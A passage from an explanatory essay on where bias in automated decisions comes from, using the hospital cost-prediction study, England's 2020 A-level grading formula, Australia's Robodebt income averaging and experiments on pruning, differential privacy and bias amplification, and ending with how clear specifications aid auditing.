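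The trouble was that cost and illness were related differently in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor, even with insurance, because of transport, work or childcare. Black patients also trust the health system less, for historical reasons, and doctors may treat them differently.

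A simplified calculation shows how this affects the scores. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a white patient's annual costs, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less. For a patient with N conditions,

cost if white = 2,000 × N

cost if Black = 2,000 × N − 1,800

A model that predicted costs perfectly would give a score of $8,000 to white patients with 4 conditions and to Black patients with 4.9. Every prediction would be correct, but a Black patient would need almost one more condition to get the same place. More data or a better learning procedure would only reproduce the $1,800 difference more exactly. In the three-part equation for the gap between two groups' predictions, this problem is measurement error, which can be large even when estimation error is zero.

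The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. For each model, they examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
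| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing total cost with chronic conditions as the prediction target nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%. The new model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. The new share is well below the 46.5% from the swaps, at least partly because the swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have, while a model has to predict them.

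Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the choice of target caused most of the bias.

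Total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget, because care programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care. There were still plausible reasons to choose it. Insurance records measure cost well, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used products by how well they predicted cost.

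### How a team settles on a target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how such choices come about in practice. One of them worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American internet company. The paper follows a project at one of its subsidiaries, which it calls CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The teams' definition of quality changed as they went along:

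1. A good lead was someone to whom a dealer could sell a car, which the teams took to mean someone whom that dealer would finance.
2. They planned to predict each dealer's decisions and match people with dealers, but few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp.
3. They turned to credit scores, which strongly influence those decisions. CarCorp had scores for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525.
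4. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became predicting whether someone's score was above 500.

The data scientist could not tell which people in the 476–525 range were above the line, and his models did little better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

Switching from matching people with dealers to classifying them by credit score would have affected who got a chance of a loan. Under the matching plan, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, but the recommendations would have followed the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices. The cut-off at 500 would have excluded everyone below it, including some people dealers might have financed before, but it might also have brought dealers customers they would not otherwise have considered. Passi and Barocas do not think either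 version is obviously fairer. The teams did not explicitly debate which was fairer, and their choices depended on what data they had and what more data would cost.

The paper also lists ways a target can produce a disparity, which roughly match the terms of the three-part equation. Measurement error is especially hard to notice because developers usually test a model on records with the same flaw. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests checking whether the proposed target also predicts related outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they compared the cost scores with blood tests.

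That check cannot help when the purpose is the problem. Passi and Barocas describe American universities that predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four discounts for richer students, who will pay the rest of their fees. The target fits the university's purpose well, and a more accurate model would only make the policy favour richer students more effectively.

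### England's A-level grades in 2020

A specification can also disadvantage people when nobody trains a model to make the decision. In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's A-levels, the exams on which most university places depend, because of the pandemic. The education secretary asked for calculated grades with a distribution similar to that of other years. The exams regulator, Ofqual, had teachers submit a grade for each pupil and rank the pupils in each subject. Teachers gave 37.7% of entries an A or A* (the top grade), compared with 25.2% in 2019.

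Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the rule that it used to bring the grades down. In all but small classes, the rule kept the teachers' ranking and ignored their grades. For each school, subject and grade, it calculated the share of pupils who should get that grade or better:

P = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in the previous three years.
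- q is the share of the 2020 pupils who would get it if they followed the national pattern for pupils with the same results in their GCSEs, the examinations taken at 16.
- p is the same prediction for the school's past pupils.
- r is the share of pupils whose earlier results were on file, in the past or in 2020, whichever is lower.

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils got an A*. The national pattern predicted 5.2% for those pupils and 6.5% for the 2020 class, and r was 0.89. So P = 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%. The class had 35 pupils, and 7.9% of 35 is 2.8, so the top three in the teachers' ranking got an A*. By the same calculation, the pupil in 35th place got a U, a fail, because a few past pupils had failed. A national adjustment afterwards could move pupils close to a grade boundary.

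If nobody at a school had got an A* in three years, c is zero. If the 2020 class also had GCSE results like those of its predecessors, q equals p, so P is zero too. The best pupil then could not get an A*, however good they were, unless the national adjustment changed the result.

Excellent GCSE results would hardly have helped this pupil, since the rule used them only to describe the class. In Ofqual's example of the national pattern, 36.1% of pupils in the top tenth by earlier results got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. Replacing one middling pupil in a class of 30 with one from the top tenth adds 0.36 to the expected number of A*s, which rounds to zero if nothing else changes. Pupils at improving schools had a similar problem, because Ofqual had decided in advance to leave trends of improvement out of the model, saying that including them risked unfairness.

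Ofqual knew about the problem of strong pupils at weak schools. The House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) records a hearing on 2 September at which an MP said that Ofqual had put the share of young people affected at about 0.2%. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied that the problem had taken up much of Ofqual's time, but that finding these pupils required human judgement, so it had relied on appeals.

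Ofqual treated small classes differently because a handful of past results is a poor basis for prediction. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils in 2020 and the number in the historical data, an average that stays close to the smaller figure. Pupils received their teachers' grades if this size was below 5, the formula's grades if it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. For example, a school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 in the earlier years had a size of 12, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 30% and the formula's grades 70%.

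Pupils in small classes benefited because teachers had been generous. About 72% of the schools and colleges entering pupils for Latin were small enough to use teachers' grades alone, compared with 9% of those entering pupils for mathematics. Taylor accepted that this gave private schools an advantage, but said the process as a whole had reduced their advantage. The thresholds could also have been set differently. In Ofqual's simulations, thresholds of 5 and 15 raised the share of A and A* grades by 0.89 percentage points, and thresholds of 1 and 10 would have raised it by 0.43.

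It is less clear that the rule disadvantaged poorer pupils as a group. The committee's chair quoted government figures showing that, at grade C and above, the drop from teachers' grades to final grades was 10.42% for pupils of lower socio-economic status and 8.34% for pupils of higher status. But Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that at A and A* the drop was larger for higher-status pupils. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) notes that the regulators' analyses did not find that the gaps between groups had widened, and that hardly anyone had reviewed individual results before their release.

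The average for poorer pupils may have been no worse than in earlier years, while a strong pupil at a school with a weak record still lost a grade they could have got at another school. Ofqual's equality analysis compared pupils by characteristics such as ethnicity, gender and socio-economic status, none of which identifies strong pupils at schools with weak records. On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government stopped treating the calculated grades as final. Pupils instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

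### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had an even simpler rule. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person's entitlement for each fortnight depended on what they had earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights, a method known as income averaging. It then compared the result with what the person had reported and treated the difference as evidence of a debt.

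Suppose someone earns 26,000 Australian dollars in 13 fortnights, at 2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13. The person reports the earnings honestly. Averaging divides 26,000 by 26 and assumes that the person earned 1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. To see the effect, imagine a simplified benefit that pays 600 dollars a fortnight, ignores the first 200 dollars of earnings and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that:

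| For the 13 fortnights on benefits | What happened | What the rule assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | 0 | 1,000 |
| Entitlement per fortnight | 600 | 200 |
| Total entitlement | 7,800 | 2,600 |

The department correctly paid 7,800 dollars, but the rule gives an entitlement of 2,600, which creates a false debt of 5,200. The averaged figures would have been right if the person had earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight.

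The errors therefore affected people whose earnings varied. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to be affected because the Australian tax year and academic year do not match. A student who worked full-time over the summer and claimed benefits during term could look like someone who had worked all year.

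The Robodebt scheme raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them, sometimes through debt collectors. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement the following year.

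The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results. Holmes wrote that averaging without other evidence was "patently unreliable", in a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted her report's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. Schneider (2023), in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, summarises the finding more strongly, saying that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law.

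### Would another target or rule have removed the disparity?

One could object that these systems only passed on inequality that already existed. Black patients receive less care than equally ill white patients, some schools get worse results than others, and casual workers have unstable incomes. One way to test this is to change only the specification and see whether the disparity remains.

In the hospital case, changing the target removes most of the bias. The bias depended on unequal spending, because cost would have been a harmless target if equally ill patients had cost the same. But it also depended on the choice of cost as the target, which the manufacturer could change even while American health care remained unequal. The new target, a count of diagnosed chronic conditions, may still understate how ill Black patients are, though to a lesser degree. A condition is recorded only when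 someone diagnoses it, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9.

The objection is stronger for the average gap between richer and poorer pupils at A-level. That gap was in schools' past results, and a rule designed to reproduce the usual pattern of grades was likely to preserve it. But the objection does not explain the cap on strong pupils at weak schools. Using teachers' grades would have removed the cap, although it would also have raised the share of A and A* grades by 12.5 percentage points and rewarded the schools that marked most generously. Ofqual had initially advised holding socially distanced exams, which would have avoided the cap by grading pupils on their own performance.

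The objection fails almost completely for Robodebt. Irregular work is a social fact, but it did not make anyone owe money, because the benefit rules assessed earnings each fortnight. In the worked case, the annual total and the division by 26 are both correct, but using payslips for the fortnights in question would reduce the debt from 5,200 dollars to zero.

A better target is not always available. The team at CarCorp could not find one in the data it had or in the free datasets it tried. It considered buying more data, but could not tell from the seller's description whether the purchase would help.

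## Can the learning procedure add bias of its own?

The manufacturer of the hospital software changed the software's target but not its learning procedure. Testing whether the learning procedure adds bias requires changing that procedure while keeping the records and the target the same.

Sara Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, argued that many researchers neglect this question because they believe that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. She thinks that design choices also contribute to harm, and that some choices are better than others. She also saw a practical reason to study them, which is that developers can repair a dataset by resampling or reweighting it only if they know in advance which characteristics will cause trouble and have complete labels for those characteristics and all their proxies. *Bias in the Machine?*, a later paper on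 AI ethics, notes that developers rarely have either the knowledge or the labels. Changing the training method may be easier than collecting all this information.

Hooker says that how long a model is trained and whether it uses privacy protection can affect its accuracy for under-represented groups. Her own earlier experiments were on compression. The medical-imaging researchers Nieto, Larrazabal and colleagues agree with her in *On the relationship between research parasites and fairness in machine learning* (2021), partly because a perfectly balanced medical dataset is often impossible to obtain.

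### Two centres for three clumps of data

The simplest example is k-means, a standard procedure that sorts data points into k clusters without a neural network. It looks for the k centres that minimise the sum of the squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Stinson reports an example from Ghadiri and co-authors in which k-means places two centres, both inside a large, spread-out group, and leaves a small, distant group with none.

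To see why, put 50 points at 0 on a line, 50 at 10 and 2 at 25. The 100 points at 0 and 10 are the majority, and the 2 at 25 are the minority. There are two sensible ways to place the centres:

| | Split the majority | Give each group a centre |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the centres | 0 and 10.6 | 5 and 25 |
| Cost from the majority | 17 | 2,500 |
| Cost from the minority | 416 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | 433 | 2,500 |

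In the first arrangement, the second centre is the average of the 50 points at 10 and the 2 at 25, which is (50 × 10 + 2 × 25) / 52 = 10.6. The minority is then 14.4 from its centre, while every majority point is within 0.6 of its own. In the second arrangement, each of the 100 majority points is 5 from its centre and adds 25 to the sum of squared distances. That sum is much smaller in the first arrangement, so k-means returns the first.

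The data contain no errors, and more data in the same proportions would not help. With these positions, the minority would need 15 members to get its own centre. Using plain distances instead of squared ones would not change the result either, since the totals would be 30 and 500.

Stinson reports that Ghadiri and co-authors made the procedure fair by changing its objective. For example, the procedure could minimise the larger of the two groups' average costs. That larger average is 208, for the minority, when the majority is split, and 25, for the majority, when the groups have separate centres, so separate centres do better under the new objective. The retailer had the same choice between minimising its average error and minimising the worse group's error. If the objective belongs to the specification, the k-means example shows that a specification can neglect a minority even when the data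 are accurate. It doesn't show that the search for a solution adds bias, because testing that requires experiments that hold the objective fixed.

### Compression

Developers often compress neural networks to run on phones and other small devices. One common method, pruning, sets many of a network's weights (its internal numbers) to zero.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested the effect on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained networks to classify whether the person in a picture was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. They trained 30 networks at each level of compression to distinguish the effect of compression from chance.

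Removing 95% of a network's weights reduced its accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the false positive rate (here, the share of people without blond hair whom the network labels blond) rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women, and roughly doubled for older men.

These are relative increases in small numbers. The men's false positive rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%, and the women's from 4.1% to about 4.4%. The false negative rate rose more for women, from 19% to 27%, than for men, from 63% to 68%. Total errors rose by about a quarter for each sex, so the experiment is weak evidence that pruning harms men in particular. The evidence on age is better, since total errors rose by 36% for older people and by 21% for younger ones. The small fall in average accuracy conceals this difference.

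Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, used the same photographs and type of network but got better results when they removed the smallest weights in the whole network, instead of a fixed share from each layer, and trained for longer. With this method they could remove 90–95% of the weights without a significant increase in bias. The accuracy of networks that predicted all 40 of CelebA's labels at once rose from 90.4% to 91.3% at 95% pruning. Above 95%, bias increased for some groups.

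How much compression reduces fairness therefore depends on details such as whether developers prune by layer or across the network. A client who wants an app that runs on a phone would probably never ask about such details.

### Privacy protection

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect a model, so that outsiders cannot learn much about that person from it. The usual way to achieve it is to change how a network learns. In ordinary training, the network processes a small batch of examples at a time. For each example, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to reduce the error on that example. Private training adds two steps:

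1. Clipping shortens any gradient that is longer than a set limit, so that no single example can have a large effect.
2. The program adds random noise to the batch's combined gradient, which hides what remains of each example's effect.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested how differentially private training affects accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits. They kept only 500 examples of the digit 8, against about 6,000 of each other digit. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97% on the 8s and 99% on the 2s. With private training, it was 98% on the 2s but only 77% on the 8s. Clipping the gradients or adding noise alone left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two.

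A random batch of 256 examples contains only two or three 8s, so the network depends heavily on each of them. It makes large errors on them, so their gradients are long. Under private training, the gradients for the 8s reached an average length of 170, while those for the common digits started at 23 and fell. Clipping limited every gradient to a length of 1, which removed far more of what the network could have learned from the 8s than from the common digits, and the noise was nearly as large as what was left. Training for longer did not close the gap.

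The same thing happened with data about people. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. When they trained a network to classify tweets as positive or negative, it reduced accuracy more for tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of the 61,000 tweets.

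Later work found that these losses are avoidable, at least in some settings. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada, De and colleagues took networks already trained on millions of ordinary pictures and trained them privately on chest X-rays, using much larger batches than usual and a network design suited to private training. On a collection of 224,000 X-rays, the private network scored 89.2% on a measure of how reliably it ranked X-rays with a given finding above those without it. The same network without privacy scored 90.0%. On a second collection, of 377,000 X-rays, the gaps between groups defined by age, sex and race were not systematically worse with privacy than without.

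The privacy guarantees in the two papers were similar in strength, so they alone can't explain the difference. Prior training can't fully explain it either, because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's face classifier also had it. But the data were very different too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov deliberately made one group scarce, while Berrada and colleagues left patient groups at their original sizes, and their comparison was less stable for the smaller groups. The better result may therefore not apply to an organisation with very few records from a minority.

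### Type of network and length of training

In the compression and privacy experiments, the group that did badly was often rare in the data. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, asked whether a gap between groups can widen during training even when each group has the same number of examples.

They took pairs of categories from a standard set of small pictures. Some pairs are easy for a network to tell apart, such as flowers and aquatic mammals, and others are hard, such as carnivores and medium-sized mammals. An easy pair and a hard pair played the part of two social groups. The researchers first trained a separate network on each pair and measured the gap in accuracy. They then trained one network on both pairs together and measured the gap again. Dividing the second gap by the first gives an amplification factor:

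k = gap after joint training / gap after separate training

If separate networks scored 95% and 85%, and a joint network had a gap of 12 points, k would be 12/10, or 1.2. A value above 1 means joint training widened the gap in favour of the group that was already easier.

Across 30 such tasks, ResNet-18, a widely used network, had a factor of 1.19, and LeNet, an older and simpler one, had a factor of 0.84. LeNet was much less accurate overall, so it may have had a smaller gap because it did badly on everyone. Comparisons within ResNet-18 avoid this problem. Its factor peaked at around 1.2 early in training and then settled a little above 1, so a developer who stopped early to save time would get a larger gap from the same data. Making the network wider brought the factor close to 1, and adding a penalty that discouraged abrupt changes in its output brought it below 1.

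Bell and Sagun also trained ResNet-18 to estimate people's ages from photographs, with equal numbers of faces in each racial category and the same distribution of ages. The network was least accurate on faces that annotators had labelled Black. In all but one comparison with another category, the gap was larger than it would have been if a separate network had been trained on each category. This is evidence against LeCun's claim that choosing a standard type of model cannot by itself disadvantage certain people. However, the comparison between types of network used animals and objects, and the experiment with faces used only one type.

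This result also complicates LeCun's remedy of equalising how often each category appears, because the frequencies here were already equal. The gaps shrank when the researchers added Black faces until that category was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others. More data can therefore correct a disparity even when a shortage of data did not cause it, but developers find out which group needs more data only after training the model.

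Longer training is not always fairer. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts (2019)* describes networks trained to minimise the error of the worst-off group. Trained to the end, they fitted every training example, leaving no training error to reduce in any group, but they still did badly on new examples from some groups. Stopping early, or penalising large weights more heavily, raised the worst-off group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A developer therefore needs to know the objective to predict whether stopping early will help a minority.

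### How a model can exaggerate its data

A model can also strengthen an association that it finds in its data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first widely used measure of this. They trained a model to label the activity in a photograph and the people and objects involved in it. For each activity they calculated a bias score:

b(cooking, woman) = cooking pictures with a woman / cooking pictures with a woman or a man

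The score was 0.66 in the training pictures and 0.84 in the model's labels for new pictures, an amplification of 0.18. The average amplification over all activities was 0.05, and it was higher for activities already strongly associated with one gender. Men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training pictures and 100% in the model's labels.

A model trained to be right as often as possible can exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Suppose that 66% of cooking pictures show women, and that the person's gender is obvious in half of the pictures and impossible to see in the other half. The model labels the clear half correctly, which gives the label "woman" to 33% of all the pictures. In the unclear half, "woman" is the better guess for every picture, so the model labels them all "woman", adding another 50%. The total is 83%, close to what Zhao and colleagues found.

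Always guessing "woman" in the unclear half gives the model a 66% chance of being right each time. If it instead guessed "woman" at random 66% of the time, its labels would match the data on average, but its accuracy on that half would fall to 0.66² + 0.34², or 55%. The step from "mainly" to "everyone" in the PULSE dispute may have the same explanation.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found two faults in the original measure. One is that it counts an object as linked to men if men appear in more than half of the pictures of it. In the collection of everyday pictures they re-examined, men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens but in about 71% of all pictures, so ovens were linked to women. The model made that link stronger, and the measure recorded this as a reduction in bias.

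The other fault was that the measure combined two different mistakes. Men appeared in 70% of the pictures with keyboards and in 83% of those that the model labelled as having one. This could mean that the model sees a man and wrongly adds a keyboard, or that it sees a keyboard and wrongly labels the person a man. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two by holding one of the true labels fixed:

- Among pictures that really showed men, the model found *fewer* keyboards than there were, 0.20% instead of 0.32%.
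- Among pictures that really had keyboards, it labelled 78% of the people as men instead of 70%.

So the fault was in how the model recognised gender. Their replacement measure gives a separate score for each direction. It links an object to a group by comparing the group's share of the pictures containing that object with its share of all the pictures. According to *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models (2023)*, a positive score means the model strengthens the association, zero means the model reproduces it unchanged, and a negative score means the model weakens it.

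Much of the amplification in this case came from the model labelling too many people as men (75.6%, when the true figure was 71.2%). When Wang and Russakovsky raised the threshold for the label "man" until the two figures matched, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own remedy, which constrains the whole set of labels to resemble the training data, had only reduced it to 0.021. Neither remedy required retraining the network.

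Changing how a network is trained can also change how much bias it adds. Iofinova and colleagues compared networks that predicted a single facial attribute with networks that predicted all 40 at once from the same photographs. For an oval face, amplification of the link with gender was 0.15 in the single-attribute networks and 0.04 in the others. For a big nose, it was 0.11 and 0.03. Many of the attributes with high amplification were hard to judge, even for people. Some, such as neckties, were impossible to see because developers usually crop the pictures so closely. This fits the explanation based on unclear pictures.

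Zero amplification is a modest goal, because a model that exactly reproduced a prejudiced employer's decisions would achieve it. Wang and Russakovsky warn that other measures are better suited to decisions about who gets jobs or loans.

Large language models are harder to study this way, because few people outside the companies that make them can retrain them. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a 2025 experiment in which Rickman took 617 real long-term care records and swapped only the gendered words. Google's Gemma model kept objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk in its summaries for men, but softened the same facts into emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. The paper attributes the difference to one model's training choices. The comparison shows that such a bias is avoidable, but it can't separate the effect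 of the learning procedure from that of the data, because the two companies also trained on different text.

### Equally accurate models that treat people differently

The records and the objective often do not determine a single best model. Researchers call this underspecification, and they call its result model multiplicity, meaning that several models perform about equally well but disagree about individuals. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. The starting weights and the order both depend on a number called the seed, which developers tend to pick arbitrarily.

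The retailer's example shows how much room this leaves. Its model made 20 mistakes among the 100 applicants in group B, selecting 15 who would leave and rejecting 5 who would stay. Suppose that another seed produces a model that treats group A in the same way, but selects 5 people from group B who would leave and rejects 15 who would stay:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over both groups | 80% | 80% |
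| Group B's selection rate | 35% | 15% |
| Group B's false negative rate | 20% | 60% |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A developer who compares only accuracy has no reason to prefer either, yet the choice costs ten good applicants from group B their interviews.

These figures are invented, but real models differ in similar ways. In Hooker and colleagues' experiment, the 30 networks with all their weights averaged 94.73% accuracy, and the 30 with half their weights removed averaged 94.81%. The researchers then compared the labels that the majority of each set gave to each photograph, and the two majorities disagreed on 638 photographs. There were only two possible labels, so one majority was right each time, and the half-pruned networks were right on about half of the 638. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, because the networks in a set were almost evenly split. In those cases,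 the label given to the person in the photograph would depend on which network the developer happened to keep.

Mislabeling someone as blond does little harm, and the experiment counted changed labels rather than changes in a gap between groups. On group gaps, Wang and Russakovsky report that the random seed has relatively little effect on accuracy but seems to affect fairness more. In one of their tests, the amplification score was 0.027 ± 0.013, so they advise researchers to publish such ranges instead of the result of a single run.

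*Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications (2021)* argues that bias can also enter when developers choose which of their trained models to deploy. Developers usually train several models with different settings and compare their performance. If they also compared the disparities between groups, they could sometimes pick a fairer model without losing accuracy. They would need to check that model on fresh data, because the best of twenty models on one sample may owe its result to chance.

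### Is the specification always to blame?

People who blame the specification can reply that it was incomplete in these cases. Nobody required the face classifier to be as accurate for darker-skinned people as for lighter-skinned ones, or k-means to give each group a centre, so the procedure met the stated objective in whatever way was easiest. The reply has some merit, because changing the specification often reduced the bias. A new objective gave the minority its own centre, and a new threshold removed nearly all the amplification in the everyday pictures.

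A more complete specification would also make it easier to say what went wrong. Suppose the retailer had required the two groups' false negative rates to be within five percentage points of each other. The second model, with rates of 20% and 60%, would then fail its specification, and the fault would lie with the training or with whoever approved the result. Without that requirement, both models meet the specification, so verification could not distinguish between them.

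But this reply has no obvious stopping point. By the same reasoning, a complete specification would also name the type of network, the pruning method, the number of training steps and the seed. It would then describe the entire program, leaving nothing to count as the learning procedure. "Bias comes from the specification" would be true by definition, so no experiment could count against it, and an auditor who accepted it would still not know whether to examine the target or the pruning method.

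The claim is testable only if we decide beforehand what counts as specification. A reasonable rule is to include whatever the organisation can state without naming a learning method. The specification would then include requirements that the model run on a phone or satisfy differential privacy, but not the batch size or the decision to remove the smallest weights in each layer.

Two learning procedures that meet the same specification can produce different disparities, so the strongest version of the claim, that the procedure adds nothing, is false. Bell and Sagun kept the pictures, the labels and the type of network the same, and the disparity still changed with the length of training.

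A more plausible version is comparative. Write D(s, p) for the disparity that results from specification s and learning procedure p. The claim is that

D varies more when s changes and p stays the same than when p changes and s stays the same.

The comparison is fair only if the organisation would accept each alternative specification for the same purpose, and each procedure meets the specification it is given, including any minimum accuracy. That excludes LeNet if its accuracy is too low to be useful. Someone must also list the specifications and procedures before seeing the results. Otherwise, a defender of the claim could keep looking for a specification that makes a large enough difference.

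Most existing studies varied either the target or the learning procedure, but not both. In the hospital case, the researchers changed the target but not the learning procedure. Researchers studying compression, privacy and length of training varied the procedure but kept the same target. The experiment with 400 engineers came closer to covering both, but it compared groups of programmers, not learning procedures.

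The retailer could run the whole test on its own system. It could train ten models to predict who stays for twelve months, using different seeds, types of network and lengths of training. It could discard any that were not accurate enough, then repeat the process with the number of callers' problems solved as the target. If the impact ratio ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 among models with the same target, while changing the target moved it by only 0.05 under any one procedure, the comparative claim would be false for that system. The retailer could then gain more by choosing carefully among its trained models than by replacing its target.

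## Why would a clear specification make a system easier to test, audit and verify?

The retailer can compare targets and training methods only because it has a record of both. If a manager had chosen whom to interview by reading the application forms, the retailer would have no procedure to rerun. A test compares results with a statement of correct behaviour, and an organisation that automates a decision has to write down choices that a person making the decision can leave vague. If bias comes from those choices, outsiders can at least inspect them, dispute them and try alternatives.

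### Questions that a manager cannot answer

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software should make discrimination easier to prove. People accused of discriminating may lie about their reasons, and often do not know them. In eye-tracking research, hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each résumé, and how they weighed what they saw is still largely unknown. Statistics are little help when the employer is small. If a firm has hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications might matter, hardly any two applicants are similar enough to compare.

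Their main example is an invented estate agency that has hired fewer women than men. A rejected woman points out that she has more schooling than the men who got jobs. The firm replies that it cares more about experience, and that the men had more of it. She says the firm made up this reason afterwards. The managers deny any prejudice, and the court has no good way to tell who is right.

Now suppose that the firm had used software. The woman's lawyers could ask for the training data, the trainer and the screener, and have experts examine them:

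1. The experts give the screener pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. Suppose that it treats them the same.
2. They look up the target, which turns out to be an employee's sales in the first year. Choosing applicants by this target disadvantages women.
3. They train a new screener to predict sales over the first two years. Suppose that the disadvantage disappears and the firm's total sales hardly change.

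American law can require an employer to justify a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. After the third step, the firm would find it hard to justify its choice of first-year sales. The experts could also calculate how much the firm's sales would fall with each reduction in the disparity, so the court would not have to guess.

The case is hypothetical, but Obermeyer and colleagues did much the same when they retrained the hospital's model on other targets. They could not have done this with doctors who picked patients by judgement.

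Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest running the trainer on invented data in which Black applicants are more productive than white ones. If the resulting screener still prefers white applicants, someone may have hidden something in the trainer. They also suggest comparing the target with the firm's history. A firm that says it chose punctuality because it values punctuality most will have trouble defending that choice if its performance reviews and promotions rewarded something else for years.

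Another of their checks can miss deliberate bias. They propose that outsiders train their own model from the firm's data, inputs and target. If the outsiders' model is much more accurate, the firm may have trained its own badly on purpose. But a retailer would pass this check if it trained two equally accurate models and deliberately chose the one that was worse for group B. To catch this, an auditor would need to see the models the retailer discarded.

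All of this depends on the records still existing. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms store every component of a system, including the training data, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Search engines and advertising systems retrain so often that their operators may keep no copy of the version that made a given decision. Public agencies often buy software from companies that treat its workings as a trade secret. Storage would cost money, but the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, offers a precedent. It made firms keep records of every transaction in a 400-trillion-dollar market for swaps, a type of financial contract.

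### When nobody wrote a specification

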